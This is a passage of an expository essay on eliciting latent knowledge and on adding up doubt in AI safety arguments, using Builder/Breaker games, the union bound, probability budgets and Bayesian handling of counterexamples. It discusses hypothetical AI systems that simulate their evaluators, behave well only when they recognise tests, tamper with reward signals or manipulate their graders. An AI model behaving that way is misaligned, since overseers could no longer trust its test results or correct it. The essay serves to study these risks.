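The problem is still open. In the 2021 report, Christiano gave perhaps a 50 per cent chance that some solution works in the worst case. After the contest, Mark Xu put the chance at maybe one in three. He said the organisation had mostly ruled out a simple trick but had not found any fundamental obstacle.

Since then, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, have proved that a large class of strategies cannot guarantee an honest system. They call the human simulator an "evaluation simulator", because something other than a person might grade the answers. An honest system gives the answer it considers most probable, while an evaluation simulator gives the answer its evaluator would consider most probable. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, both systems get perfect scores there, even if the evaluator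 would make mistakes under other conditions. A training strategy that does not favour one equally capable system over another may therefore produce either one. For example, a system that learns from an engineer's correct verdicts on computer programs might learn to recognise correct programs or to predict the engineer's verdict. The difference would appear only when a program has a fault too subtle for the engineer to find.

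Their result is stronger if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a system can learn to predict, because then every system that maximises its score under all conditions is an evaluation simulator.

The impossibility proof covers strategies that depend only on how the system behaves. It does not rule out using information about the reporter's internal computation, which Christiano and colleagues had already concluded they would probably have to do. Friedl and colleagues do not propose a solution, and they also assume that people and the AI system describe the world with the same variables, which avoids the difficulty in Christiano's story about atoms.

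Experiments have made some progress on easier versions of the problem. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method for eliciting a language model's existing knowledge without human labels. On a task at which such models far outperform people, the method reached 80 per cent accuracy, the same as training on correct labels, while human annotators reached 60 per cent. But the method fails when nothing leads the model to the concept that people have in mind. The paper demonstrates this with a made-up preference for poems that mention the sun. The model was asked only to choose the better poem, so it had no way to discover the preference.

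*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) starts from the distinction between the direct translator and the human simulator. The method trains a model on judgements from evaluators of varying quality and tells it how good each evaluator is, in the hope that in use it will answer as an ideal evaluator would want. The contest judges discussed a similar idea in 2022. They worried that the model would learn how the training data was produced at each level of quality, and would behave badly when asked for a level that nobody could have supplied. In a 2026 post on automating alignment research, Anthropic still gives eliciting latent knowledge as an example of a task that is hard to supervise, unlike problems such as deception, which have public benchmarks.

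In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano now hopes to find mechanistic explanations of a neural network's behaviour in training, use them to predict how it will behave in new situations, and then use those predictions to train it better. Such an explanation might show that a model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. He gives the Alignment Research Center about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. His earlier estimate of 50 per cent was for a different claim, that a worst-case solution to one problem exists at all.

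### Worst-case and probabilistic standards

Friedl and colleagues prove that a strategy may produce an evaluation simulator, without saying how often it would. Under the worst-case standard, that possibility is enough to reject the strategy. Christiano and colleagues chose this standard partly because they fear a method that works for human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, with little warning and little time to replace it. They also expect the standard to speed up research, since they can test many strategies on paper against simple cases without waiting for experiments. There is a separate dispute about whether the standard sends researchers in the wrong direction.

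Demski illustrates his looser, probabilistic standard with a coin example in the comments on his post. Builder relies on at least one of several coins landing heads, and Breaker objects that they could all land tails. With ten fair coins, the chance of that is 1 in 1,024, which might be too high if all tails would be catastrophic. With billions of coins, Builder can reasonably dismiss the objection. Under the worst-case standard, the objection would succeed in both cases, because all the coins could still land tails.

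In the first round of the SmartVault game, Builder might try to rule out the human simulator by assuming that training has at least a 95 per cent chance of producing the direct translator. Breaker could continue the round by pointing out that a larger predictor makes the direct translator more complex, and asking why gradient descent would still find it. Builder could then run experiments with small models, and Breaker could question whether the results would carry over to much more capable ones.

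Builder would also have to assume that the labels probably contain no human mistakes that the system can learn to predict. If they do, Friedl and colleagues' harsher result applies, and a fully capable system is certain to be an evaluation simulator. Breaker could search the labels for such a mistake.

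## How much doubt can the assumptions carry between them?

Under Demski's looser standard, Builder may rely on assumptions that are only probably true. The doubt about a claim is the probability that it is false. Whether Builder can use an assumption with a doubt of 2 per cent depends on how much doubt there already is about the rest of the argument, so the players need a way to add doubts up.

### The sum of the doubts

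If an argument is valid, the doubt about its conclusion is at most the sum of the doubts about its assumptions. The proof takes two steps. A valid argument can have a false conclusion only if at least one of its assumptions is false, so the conclusion is no more likely to be false than that. And the chance that at least one assumption is false is at most the sum of the separate chances. Adding them up counts every situation in which something fails, and counts it more than once if several assumptions fail together. Mathematicians call this second step the union bound. With u for doubt, C for the conclusion and A1 to An for the assumptions, the rule is:

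u(C) ≤ u(A1) + u(A2) + … + u(An)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits the first proof to Patrick Suppes in 1966. The philosopher Ernest Adams then built a logic of uncertain premises around it. Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, illustrates the union bound with a matchbox and two broken matches, one 0.9 and the other 0.8 times as long as the box. If both lie lengthwise in the box, they must overlap for at least 0.7 of its length. In the same way, if one claim is 90 per cent probable and another is 80 per cent probable, the chance that both are true is at least 70 per cent. The doubt about the pair is therefore at most 30 per cent, the sum of the 10 per cent doubt about the first claim and the 20 per cent doubt about the second.

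Suppose the company with the AI system has a doubt of 2 per cent about A1 (the tests' coverage), 2 per cent about A2 (the same behaviour in use as in tests) and 1 per cent about A3 (the graders' reliability). These should be its doubts after seeing the test result, because a system is more likely to pass if the graders miss things. The logs leave no doubt about the result itself. The doubt about the conclusion is then at most 5 per cent. The exact chance that some assumption fails depends on how often the failures coincide:

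| How the failures are related | Chance that at least one assumption fails |
|---|---|
| They never coincide | 2% + 2% + 1% = 5% |
| They are independent | 1 − (0.98 × 0.98 × 0.99) ≈ 4.9% |
| They overlap fully | 2% |

In the last row, A1 and A2 fail in exactly the same circumstances, and A3 fails only in some of those. A single cause could produce something close to this. A testing team in a hurry might have forgotten some uses of the system, filled the tests with dummy data and skimmed the transcripts.

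The company gains very little by claiming independence, since that lowers the total only from 5 to 4.9 per cent, and it would have to defend the claim. Adams and Levine (1975), in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, do not assume independence, because they regard it as something that people learn from evidence and that logic cannot supply. They prove that without it nobody can improve on the sum if the argument needs every one of its premises. (Adams also has a tighter bound for arguments that can spare some premises.)

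The choice of method matters more when the doubts are large. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examine part of a cyberattack safety case which claims that people could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the AI system offline within seven days. For illustration, they give three of the supporting claims probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8. If nothing else were in doubt, multiplying these would give the claim a probability of 43 per cent, while adding up the doubts would guarantee only 30 per cent. The sum is exact only when no two of the assumptions can fail together, though Barrett and colleagues describe it as exact when the doubts are independent.

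Many small doubts can also add up to a large one. In a lottery with a million tickets, "ticket 1 will not win" is almost certain, and so is the same claim about each of the others. Together these claims imply that no ticket will win, which is false. If an argument needs fifty assumptions, each with a doubt of 2 per cent, the doubts add up to 100 per cent, so the rule guarantees nothing about the conclusion.

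The rule also requires the argument to be valid. Edgington imagines a tennis competition in which Mary is 90 per cent likely to beat John, and John is 80 per cent likely to beat Sue. Someone can consistently believe this and think that Mary has no chance against Sue, because a player who beats John need not beat everyone John beats. But anyone who gets a higher test mark than John must also outscore everyone he outscores, so if the figures were about test marks, Mary would have to be at least 70 per cent likely to outscore Sue. Before the company found A2, its argument was invalid in the same way as the tennis one, so even near certainty about A1 and A3 would have put no limit on the probability of harm.

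### Why 5 per cent is not the probability of harm

Even if the testers forgot about drug orders and A1 is false, the system may still handle those orders well. So the probability of serious harm is at most 5 per cent and could be much lower.

To calculate the probability of serious harm, the company would have to estimate how likely such harm is if an assumption fails. If that estimate were one in ten, the probability of serious harm would be at most 0.5 per cent. But the safety argument can't support that estimate, because it only covers what happens when all the assumptions hold. The company would need separate evidence, such as a record of similar systems that did no harm even though their makers had overlooked something. Without such evidence, it would be cautious to treat the whole 5 per cent as a risk of serious harm.

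### Setting a budget and dividing it

A probability budget is the total doubt that a safety argument may carry. It depends on how bad the harm would be and how much risk people will tolerate. In the simplest version, the company divides the expected loss it can accept by the cost of the harm. If it can accept an expected loss of $1 million and the harm would cost $20 million, the budget is 5 per cent. If the harm would cost $20 billion, the budget is 0.005 per cent, and an argument with 5 per cent doubt is useless. The calculation is cruder when the harm is to people who never agreed to the risk, who might reasonably want a smaller budget than the company does.

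*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) takes its title from the principle that a larger harm lowers the probability worth worrying about. An obvious objection is that anyone could then block anything by alleging a large enough disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the objection has little bearing on AI, where the probabilities people claim are far from tiny. This is fair for AI as things stand, but it leaves open how small a budget should become when the harm is extreme.

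For large airliners, European and American guidance requires any catastrophic failure condition to be extremely improbable, which means a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. Regulators derived this limit from past accident rates. Historically there was about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of them. Regulators reasoned that a new design should do no worse, so they allowed one such accident per ten million hours for all system failures together. They then assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions, and divided the allowance equally among them.

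The same sum justifies this division, because the chance that at least one of the hundred failures happens in a given hour is at most a hundred times one in a billion, no matter how the failures are related.

A company does not have to make the shares equal. With three assumptions and a 5 per cent budget, equal shares would be about 1.7 per cent each. The company gives A3 only 1 per cent because it can check the graders fairly easily with planted harms. It leaves 2 per cent each for A1 and A2, where further evidence is harder to get. If Breaker then persuades the company that its doubt about A1 should be 4 per cent, the total rises to 7 per cent. Removing all doubt about A3 would only bring the total down to 6 per cent, so the company would have to reduce its doubt about A1 or A2 to get back within budget.

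The shares shrink quickly as an argument grows. The part of the cyberattack case that Barrett and colleagues examined has just seven components, and for 95 per cent confidence in the whole, each component needs about 99.3 per cent. They get the same figure whether they add the doubts or multiply the probabilities. They expect that developers would find this level very hard to reach, particularly where a component depends on predicting the future, and a complete safety case has many more components. (Whether people can supply such precise probabilities at all is a separate problem.)

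Engineers in established fields can often look up how much assurance they need. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which sets out a method for building and assessing safety cases, mentions standards that grade systems from safety integrity level 1 to 4, or from design assurance level E to A, and set stricter requirements for higher grades. Barrett and colleagues noted in early 2025 that no comparable standard existed for frontier AI, so developers had to decide how much assurance was enough.

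### Doubt about the reasoning itself

So far the company has assumed that its reasoning is valid, but it has already overlooked one assumption and may have overlooked another. Lewis Carroll's Tortoise showed why "the conclusion follows" should not be listed as an assumption, but any doubt about it still counts towards the total. If the company thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that its reasoning has a gap, its doubt about the conclusion can be as high as 6 per cent. To stay within a budget of 5 per cent, it has to leave some of it for mistakes in its reasoning.

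When the claimed risk is tiny, this doubt can be far larger than everything else. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is the probability of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then the overall probability is:

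P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The first term covers the cases in which the argument is sound, and the second covers those in which it is flawed. Suppose the argument has only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that even if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is only one in a thousand. The first term is then just under the report's figure of one in a billion. The second is one in a thousand times one in a thousand, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

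The result also depends on the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. If that chance were one in a million rather than one in a thousand, the total would be only about two in a billion. Ord and colleagues concede that nobody is likely to have accurate values for these terms, but they think crude estimates are enough to show when to distrust a very small figure.

One in a thousand is, if anything, too low an estimate of how often arguments are flawed. Ord and colleagues cite a study which estimated that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. A paper can also have a serious flaw and never be retracted. To make the estimate less of a guess, Ord and colleagues divide soundness into whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model built from it is adequate, and whether the calculations are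 correct. Calculations can go wrong even when the arithmetic is simple and lives depend on it. Hospital staff, for example, get roughly 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong.

Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, uncertainty about an argument could just as easily mean that the risk is lower than the report claims as that it is higher. But a risk of one in a billion can fall only slightly, and it can rise a great deal. For the same reason, the correction hardly matters when the claimed risk is already substantial, where it might turn 10 per cent into 10.001 per cent.

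The correction matters a great deal for some claims about particle colliders. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, at a conference in Oxford, gave probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. To accept that figure outright, a listener would have to believe that the chance of a flaw in the reasoning, multiplied by the chance of disaster if the reasoning is flawed, is also below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument about a new experiment is that reliable. The collider may well be extremely safe, but the evidence cannot justify a probability that low.

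It is still possible to establish low risks under the formula. A second argument helps if it could not fail for the same reasons as the first, because catastrophe would then be a concern mainly if both arguments were flawed. A single argument can also support some of its claims in more than one way, though no argument can fully account for the possibility that it is itself mistaken.

### Accepting an assumption and then forgetting the doubt

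To add up the doubts, the company has to keep track of each one through to the conclusion. Researchers often simplify this by deciding whether an assumption is good enough and, if it is, reasoning as though it were true.

The economists Ellis and Spiegler (2024) modeled this habit mathematically in *Identifying Assumptions and Research Dynamics*. In one of their examples, a researcher wants to measure how altruistic people are, but her subjects also want the experimenter to think well of them. Each result is the sum of true altruism, some fraction of the wish to look good, and random noise. A well-designed experiment makes the fraction small. The researcher can't separate the two motives, so she has to assume the fraction is zero. She runs the experiment only if that assumption would not distort the expected results too much, and she then updates her beliefs as if the assumption were exactly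 right.

Suppose true altruism is worth 10 points and the wish to look good is worth 5, and that in the experiments she accepts, the fraction averages 0.2. The results will average 10 + (0.2 × 5), or 11. After enough experiments, she will be practically certain that true altruism is worth 11 points. Ellis and Spiegler call this outcome "false certitude". Her threshold becomes stricter as she learns, because a small distortion matters more when she is already fairly sure of the answer. But in their model it never becomes strict enough to remove the error.

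The habit is useful because, as Ellis and Spiegler point out, a simple assumption is easier to explain than a whole set of beliefs about everything that might have gone wrong, and it helps researchers reach agreement. But the researcher they describe throws away informative experiments that fall just short of the threshold, and never accounts for her remaining uncertainty about the ones that pass.

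Their threshold limits distortion, but a threshold on probability fails to track doubt in much the same way. If the company accepted any assumption that is at least 95 per cent probable, A1, A2 and A3 would all qualify. So would ten assumptions that are each exactly 95 per cent probable. If those ten were independent, the chance that all of them are true would be only about 60 per cent. Without independence, adding up the doubts guarantees only that the chance is at least 50 per cent. If a hospital then cited the company's conclusion as an accepted fact in its own safety argument, that argument would leave out the doubt altogether.

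Lawyers have argued about a similar puzzle for decades. To win a civil case in the United States, a plaintiff usually has to show that her claim is more likely true than not. A negligence claim has several elements, including that the defendant breached a duty, that the breach caused an injury, and that the injury did damage. Suppose the jury thinks each of these three is 60 per cent likely. If they are independent, the probability that all three are true is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.216, so her claim is probably false. She will still win if the jury checks each element separately, but she will lose if it considers the claim as a whole.

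This is known as the conjunction problem. Schwartz and Sober (2017), in *The Conjunction Problem and the Logic of Jury Findings*, think it has an easy solution, which is to require plaintiffs to prove the whole claim above the threshold as well as each element. They argue that jury instructions in most American jurisdictions are compatible with this rule. The rule makes the standard for each element demanding, since with four independent elements of equal strength, each has to be more than about 84 per cent probable before the whole claim is more likely than not. Some people find this unfair to plaintiffs, but Schwartz and Sober answer that this feeling is no reason to change the arithmetic.

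They add that 0.216 is often too low, because the elements of a real claim are seldom independent. Evidence that the defendant drove dangerously also makes it more likely that the driving caused the injury. The jury should therefore multiply the probability of the first element by the probability of the second given the first, and so on. For three elements at 60 per cent each, the probability that all are true could be as high as 60 per cent, if they are true in exactly the same circumstances. It could also be zero, since the three doubts of 40 per cent add up to 120 per cent, which is enough for at least one element to be false in every circumstance.

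Allen and Stein, in *Evidence, Probability, and the Burden of Proof*, reject the probabilistic account. They think juries should, and generally do, compare the two sides' stories and ask which makes more sense of the evidence. This suits a court, which has to decide between two parties, better than it suits a safety argument, because the company's story could be much more convincing than Breaker's and still leave a 20 per cent chance of serious harm.

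The company could adapt Schwartz and Sober's solution by using a threshold for each assumption only as a first check and basing its decision on the total doubt. If it allowed 5 per cent doubt in total across four equally doubtful assumptions, each would need a probability of at least 98.75 per cent, with no allowance for mistakes in the reasoning.

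## How far should a counterexample lower confidence in an assumption?

If Breaker describes a case in which an assumption is false, and that case has probability c, then the assumption has a probability of at most 1 − c. For example, suppose the company thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that its system double-checks doses only when it sees a dummy patient number. The company can then be at most 99 per cent confident in A2, the assumption that the system behaves in use as it does in tests.

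In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Demski asks whether such a case leaves the assumption less probable than the argument requires. The company allowed 2 per cent for A2 within its 5 per cent budget, so it can accept this case if there are no others.

Demski's coin example allows an exact comparison, because the assumption that at least one coin lands heads fails only if every coin lands tails. For ten fair coins, the chance of this is 1 in 1,024, which is well within an allowance of 2 per cent but far too high if the harm is so bad that the allowance is 0.005 per cent. Fifteen coins would meet the stricter allowance, and thirty would bring the chance below one in a billion, provided that the coins are fair and land independently. But if there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that all the coins came from a faulty batch with tails on both sides, the chance that the assumption fails stays above 1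 in 10,000 however many coins Builder adds.

### One case that stands for many

The system could also tell tests from real use by signs other than the patient number. Breaker might point out that every test order carries the same date, that test sessions end after a few messages, and that the simulated pharmacy never rejects an order. Suppose the company gives a 1 per cent probability to the system relying on each of these four signs, including the patient number, and thinks it would rely on at most one, so the probabilities add up to 4 per cent. Any one of these cases would fit within the 2 per cent the company allowed for A2, but together they exceed it and raise the total doubt from 5 per cent to 7.

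Breaker does not have to describe all four. Once the company has heard about the patient numbers, it can infer that tests differ from real use in many small ways, and it should estimate the chance that the system relies on any of them. This is harder than judging a single story, because nobody has listed all the members of the family. But A2 is false if any member is real, so the company should compare the allowance with this estimate rather than with the single story's probability.

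Thinking about the family also keeps the company from being too reassured by a repair. Replacing the dummy patient numbers with realistic ones would remove 1 percentage point of doubt and leave the other 3.

Demski gives an example from AI training. To discourage wireheading, Everitt and colleagues proposed letting people give feedback on hypothetical situations as well as the current one. People could then describe the system tampering with its reward signal and give that situation a low score. Demski thinks this is significant progress, but Breaker can reply that the system might try to manipulate whoever scores the hypothetical situations. The proposal blocks one counterexample in the family, but Builder still needs a reason to think the others are improbable.

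### Cases the doubt already covers

A new counterexample doesn't always justify more doubt. The company set aside 2 per cent for A2 because the system might behave differently in use. If it chose that figure because the system might have picked up some quirk of the tests, the figure already covers the dummy patient number. Breaker has described that possibility in more detail, but raising the doubt to 3 per cent would count it twice, so the figure should stay at 2.

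Now suppose the company chose 2 per cent by thinking only about deceit, in which a system recognises a test and behaves well to pass it. That figure doesn't cover a system that has innocently learned a bad rule about patient numbers, so the 1 per cent chance of such a system raises the doubt about A2 to 3 per cent.

The company can distinguish these situations only if it recorded what the 2 per cent was for. It might have written down 1 per cent for deceit, 0.7 per cent for quirks of the tests, and 0.3 per cent for anything it had not thought of. The patient-number case, at 1 per cent, belongs under quirks and is already too big for that entry. So the company has contradicted itself, and must either raise the entry or decide that 1 per cent was too high for the case. The 1 − c bound cannot tell it which. Someone with excellent evidence that A2 is 99.5 per cent probable should conclude that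 the case is at most 0.5 per cent probable, even if the story sounds convincing. (Detail can make a story seem more probable than it is, which is a reason to check the estimate for the case first.)

### What the search itself reveals

Even a counterexample that the company had already allowed for can lower confidence in the assumption if Breaker found it in ten minutes, because such a quick find suggests that there are more. A long search that finds nothing suggests that there are few. Bayes' theorem gives the amount by which confidence should change.

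Suppose the company is 90 per cent sure of an assumption before anyone attacks it. Suppose also that Breaker will come up with a convincing counterexample with probability 0.6 if the assumption is false and 0.1 if it is true. The second probability is above zero because a story about an AI system can be convincing and still describe something that never happens.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 such assumptions, 900 are true and 100 are false. Breaker finds convincing counterexamples to 90 of the true ones and 60 of the false ones. Of these 150 assumptions, 90 are true, so finding a convincing counterexample lowers the company's confidence from 0.9 to 0.6. Breaker finds nothing against the other 850, of which 810 are true, so finding nothing raises confidence to 810 ÷ 850, or about 0.95.

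A single convincing counterexample thus raises the probability that the assumption is false from 10 per cent to 40, but the assumption is still more likely to be true than false. In the discussion beneath his post, Demski wonders whether players tend to treat counterexamples as knockdown arguments and forget to go back to proposals that once looked unpromising. On these figures, treating every convincing counterexample as conclusive would mean discarding a true assumption in 90 cases out of 150.

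A failed search for a counterexample cuts the doubt roughly in half. If each searcher's chance of success did not depend on what the others had missed, two failed searches would leave the doubt at just over 2 per cent, and three at just under 1 per cent. People who trained together and read the same papers are likely to miss the same things, so a second failed search by a colleague reduces the doubt by less than this.

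The company should also avoid counting the same counterexample twice. If it lowers its confidence to 0.6 because Breaker found the patient-number case, it should not then subtract the probability of that case.

### A search that could not have succeeded

All of this depends on Breaker's skill. If Breaker has no chance of finding a counterexample even if the assumption is false, a failed search should leave confidence at exactly 0.9. Searchers may not realise that they lack the necessary skill.

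The bunkbed conjecture, which Kasteleyn posed in 1985, is about any network of points and links with a copy placed directly above it. Vertical posts join some of the points to their copies. Each link in the two layers breaks at random with some fixed probability, while the posts always hold. According to the conjecture, for any two points in the lower layer, a path between them is at least as likely to survive as a path from the first point to the copy of the second. This seems obvious, since getting to the upper layer looks like an extra task. Mathematicians proved the conjecture for several kinds of network but could not prove it for all networks.

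Gladkov, Pak and Zimin (2025), in *The bunkbed conjecture is false*, refuted the conjecture with a network of 7,222 points and 14,442 links. They had earlier searched for a counterexample by computer. They checked every connected network of up to eight points and found that even a stronger version held. They then adapted a machine-learning method that had already disproved five open problems in graph theory, and ran it on a university computing cluster with networks of 20 and 30 points. The conjecture appeared to hold at every stage. As the search went on, the gap between the two probabilities shrank below 0.01, about the smallest difference their 4,000 random trials per network could detect.

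The true counterexample is a network of 7,222 points in which the two probabilities differ by less than 10⁻⁴³³¹. Gladkov and colleagues calculate that the same construction works with 82 points, but the difference is still only about 10⁻⁴⁷. Their search would almost certainly have failed to find a counterexample even if the conjecture was false, so its failure was practically no evidence that the conjecture was true. They add that most failed attempts by other researchers went unreported, which made it hard to know how much searching the conjecture had survived.

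A theoretical approach succeeded after a computational one had failed. In 2024 Hollom had refuted a version of the conjecture in which each link joins three points at once, using an example with only six such links. Gladkov and colleagues replaced each of those links with an ordinary network of 1,205 points that behaves enough like a three-way link for the counterexample to still work.

The company could make the same mistake with A2. If the system behaves dangerously in one real order out of a million, a trial of 4,000 orders has about a 0.4 per cent chance of revealing it. A clean trial would therefore be almost no evidence that the system lacks that fault.

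### How good are the searchers?

To judge how much a search should change its confidence in an assumption, the company needs to know how often the searcher finds a counterexample when one exists, and how often the searcher reports one when none exists. Researchers have begun to measure both rates for language models in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer.

*Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) introduced REFUTE, a benchmark of 324 incorrect programs that people submitted to online programming contests. For each program, the model has to produce a permitted input that leads to the wrong output. The best models of early 2025 managed this for fewer than 9 per cent of the programs, although their contest ratings suggested they could solve up to 48 per cent of the problems from scratch. Giving them the correct solution hardly helped.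 If Breaker were one of these models and found no counterexample, the company's confidence would rise only from 0.9 to 0.91, even if Breaker never raised a false alarm.

The REFUTE score is low partly because Sinha and colleagues threw out programs that random inputs could break, and gave priority to programs that had passed all the contest's tests before a human expert found the flaw. Newer models have done better on a different task. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) made false statements by removing one condition from each of a set of undergraduate mathematics theorems. Six commercial models found valid counterexamples to between 42 and 58 per cent of these statements. The higher scores don't necessarily reflect progress alone, because a textbook theorem with a missing condition may be much easier to refute than a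 program that experts struggled to break. *Learning to Disprove* (2026) reports that training also helps, with its specially trained model finding more formal counterexamples than general-purpose models did on all three of its benchmarks.

Training can also make a searcher worse. Zouak and colleagues trained a small model only on counterexamples and then asked it about 347 true theorems. It called 70 per cent of them false. Before this training it had called 2.6 per cent of them false and had usually not reached a verdict. If Breaker likewise objected to 70 per cent of true assumptions, and to every false one, an objection would lower the company's confidence only from 0.9 to 0.86. The researchers largely fixed the problem with further training that rewarded only valid counterexamples. This training scored giving up no lower than a wrong answer, and the model learned to give up more often.

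These studies used statements whose truth the researchers already knew. Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, sampled 200 open conjectures at random from recent mathematics papers and gave them to OpenAI models in three passes. Each pass used a stronger model or setting, and took up only the conjectures that the previous one had left unresolved:

| Pass | Conjectures attempted | Proposed counterexamples | Proposed proofs |
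|---|---|---|---|
| First | 200 | 49 | 33 |
| Second | 118 | 15 | 11 |
| Third | 92 | 6 | 11 |

The first pass missed 21 of the 70 counterexamples. If all 70 are correct and every other conjecture is true, it caught 70 per cent of the false conjectures. If any of the others are false, it caught a smaller share. The later models saw the earlier attempts, so the table does not show what repeated independent searches would find.

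No expert has checked the 70. Jenne and colleagues had fresh copies of the same models review them, and the copies rejected 15 to 20 per cent of the results from the first two passes. Many of the rest seem to depend on loose wording. One model refuted a conjecture about graphs with a single-point graph, which the mathematicians who posed the conjecture probably didn't mean to include.

A counterexample like that refutes only the wording of an assumption, so the intended claim remains about as probable as before. A1 is the assumption that the tests cover every kind of situation in which the system could do serious harm. Breaker could refute that wording by pointing out that no test involves a hospital on the Moon. The company should then reword A1 without changing its confidence in the intended claim.

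### Cases nobody has thought of

Even an excellent searcher can report only the cases that someone thinks of. In his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*, the philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that this has repeatedly been a problem in science. Scientists accept a theory because it does better than every alternative they have considered, and later generations accept a different theory that also fits the old evidence but had not occurred to anyone at the time. One of his examples is Darwin's theory of heredity, in which the organs of the parents' bodies send particles to their reproductive cells. According to Stanford, Darwin never considered that parents and children might be alike because both grow from the same inherited material. Stanford calls such theories unconceived alternatives, and infers that today's scientists are probably overlooking some too.

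Some philosophers who think that our best scientific theories are roughly true reply to Stanford that many more people now search for alternatives, with better methods and instruments, so nineteenth-century failures are a poor guide to the present. Others reply that an overlooked theory often preserves much of what its predecessor got right, so overlooking it does less damage than he suggests.

That second answer doesn't help the company much. A theory can be useful even if it is only roughly true, but a safety argument can fail because of one wrong detail, such as the patient number. The answer about better searching could help if the company has searched well. It would be convincing if many skilled people with different backgrounds had attacked A2 for a year, but much less so if two colleagues had spent an afternoon on it.

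Stanford's argument also applies equally to every assumption, so the company can't use it to decide which one to distrust. It does support keeping some doubt in reserve for cases nobody has described. The company could estimate how much from its own record. Suppose twenty assumptions behind its earlier products survived internal review, and one later failed for a reason no reviewer had mentioned. That suggests a reserve of around 5 per cent for each new assumption, which is more than the company allowed for A2 in total. Twenty assumptions are too few for a precise estimate, but to justify a lower figure the company would need some reason to think A2 is safer than the earlier ones.

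If Breaker then describes a case that surprises everyone, the company can subtract that case's probability from the reserve. But it should be cautious about subtracting the full amount, because the surprise is also evidence that the reviewers have been missing things.

### Which assumption should take the blame?

Sometimes a case shows that at least one assumption in the argument is false without showing which one. Suppose the company tries the system at one hospital before release. The system orders a dangerous dose, and a pharmacist stops it. If A1, A2 and A3 were all true, a system that had passed its tests would not have done this, so at least one of them is false. Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher, pointed out that scientists face this problem whenever a prediction fails, because they derive predictions from a theory together with other assumptions, called auxiliary hypotheses.

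The philosopher Jon Dorling thought that probability theory could determine which assumption to blame. *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (Dorling, 1982) restates an example he had published in 1979. Astronomers had observed that the Moon was gradually speeding up. Laplace calculated that Newton's theory explained this, and his contemporaries saw it as a triumph. Adams later found a mistake in the calculation, and the corrected result no longer matched the observation. Astronomers kept Newton's theory and gave up the auxiliary hypothesis that effects such as tidal friction were too small to matter.

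This can look like dogmatism, but Dorling argues that it was reasonable. He gives Newton's theory, T, a starting probability of 0.9 and the auxiliary hypothesis, H, a probability of 0.6, and treats them as independent. T and H together rule out the observation. If H is false, some extra influence on the Moon's apparent motion could account for the observation equally well whether T is true or false. If H is true and T is false, a rival theory of gravity has to account for it, and Dorling estimates that only a fiftieth of the probability belonging to the rivals went to theories that could. Multiplying each starting probability by the relative chance of the observation, and rescaling so that the results add up to 1, gives the new probabilities:

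| Combination | Starting probability | Relative chance of the observation | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T and H both true | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T true, H false | 0.36 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.897 |
| T false, H true | 0.06 | 1/50 | 0.0012 | 0.003 |
| T and H both false | 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.100 |

The probability of Newton's theory (T) falls only from 0.9 to 0.897, while that of the auxiliary hypothesis (H) falls from 0.6 to 0.003. H still falls much more than T if it starts out more probable. With starting probabilities of 0.6 for T and 0.9 for H, T falls to 0.56 and H to 0.067.

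Confidence in Newton's theory stays high because almost none of its rivals could explain the observation either. Dorling contrasts this with Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would decline under capitalism. Rival theories could easily explain why living standards rose instead, so the failed prediction counts heavily against Marx's theory.

Michael Strevens, in *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses* (2001), objects that the standard Bayesian solution begs the question against people who think the problem has no solution. His alternative isolates the effect of learning that T and H are not both true. With Dorling's starting figures, this means deleting the first row of the table and dividing the other starting probabilities by their sum, 0.46. T then falls to 0.36 ÷ 0.46, or 0.78, and H falls to 0.06 ÷ 0.46, or 0.13.

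Under Strevens's approach, the hypothesis that started out less probable loses more probability. If T starts at 0.6 and H at 0.9, T falls to 0.13 under Strevens's approach and to 0.56 under Dorling's. The two approaches agree if the observation is equally likely under each of the three combinations in which T, H or both are false. *The Quine-Duhem Thesis* compares the two approaches and favors Dorling's.

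The company can use both in turn. At first it knows only that at least one assumption is false. Its doubts about A1, A2 and A3 were 2, 2 and 1 per cent, so if it ignores the small chance that two failed together, A1 and A2 are each 40 per cent likely to be the false one, and A3 is 20 per cent likely. The company then considers that the tests included many orders for this drug and that experienced pharmacists graded them. It judges that this error is ten times as likely if A2 is false as if A1 or A3 is. The ratio of 2 to 2 to 1 becomes 2 to 20 to 1, which makes A2 87 per cent likely to be the false one.

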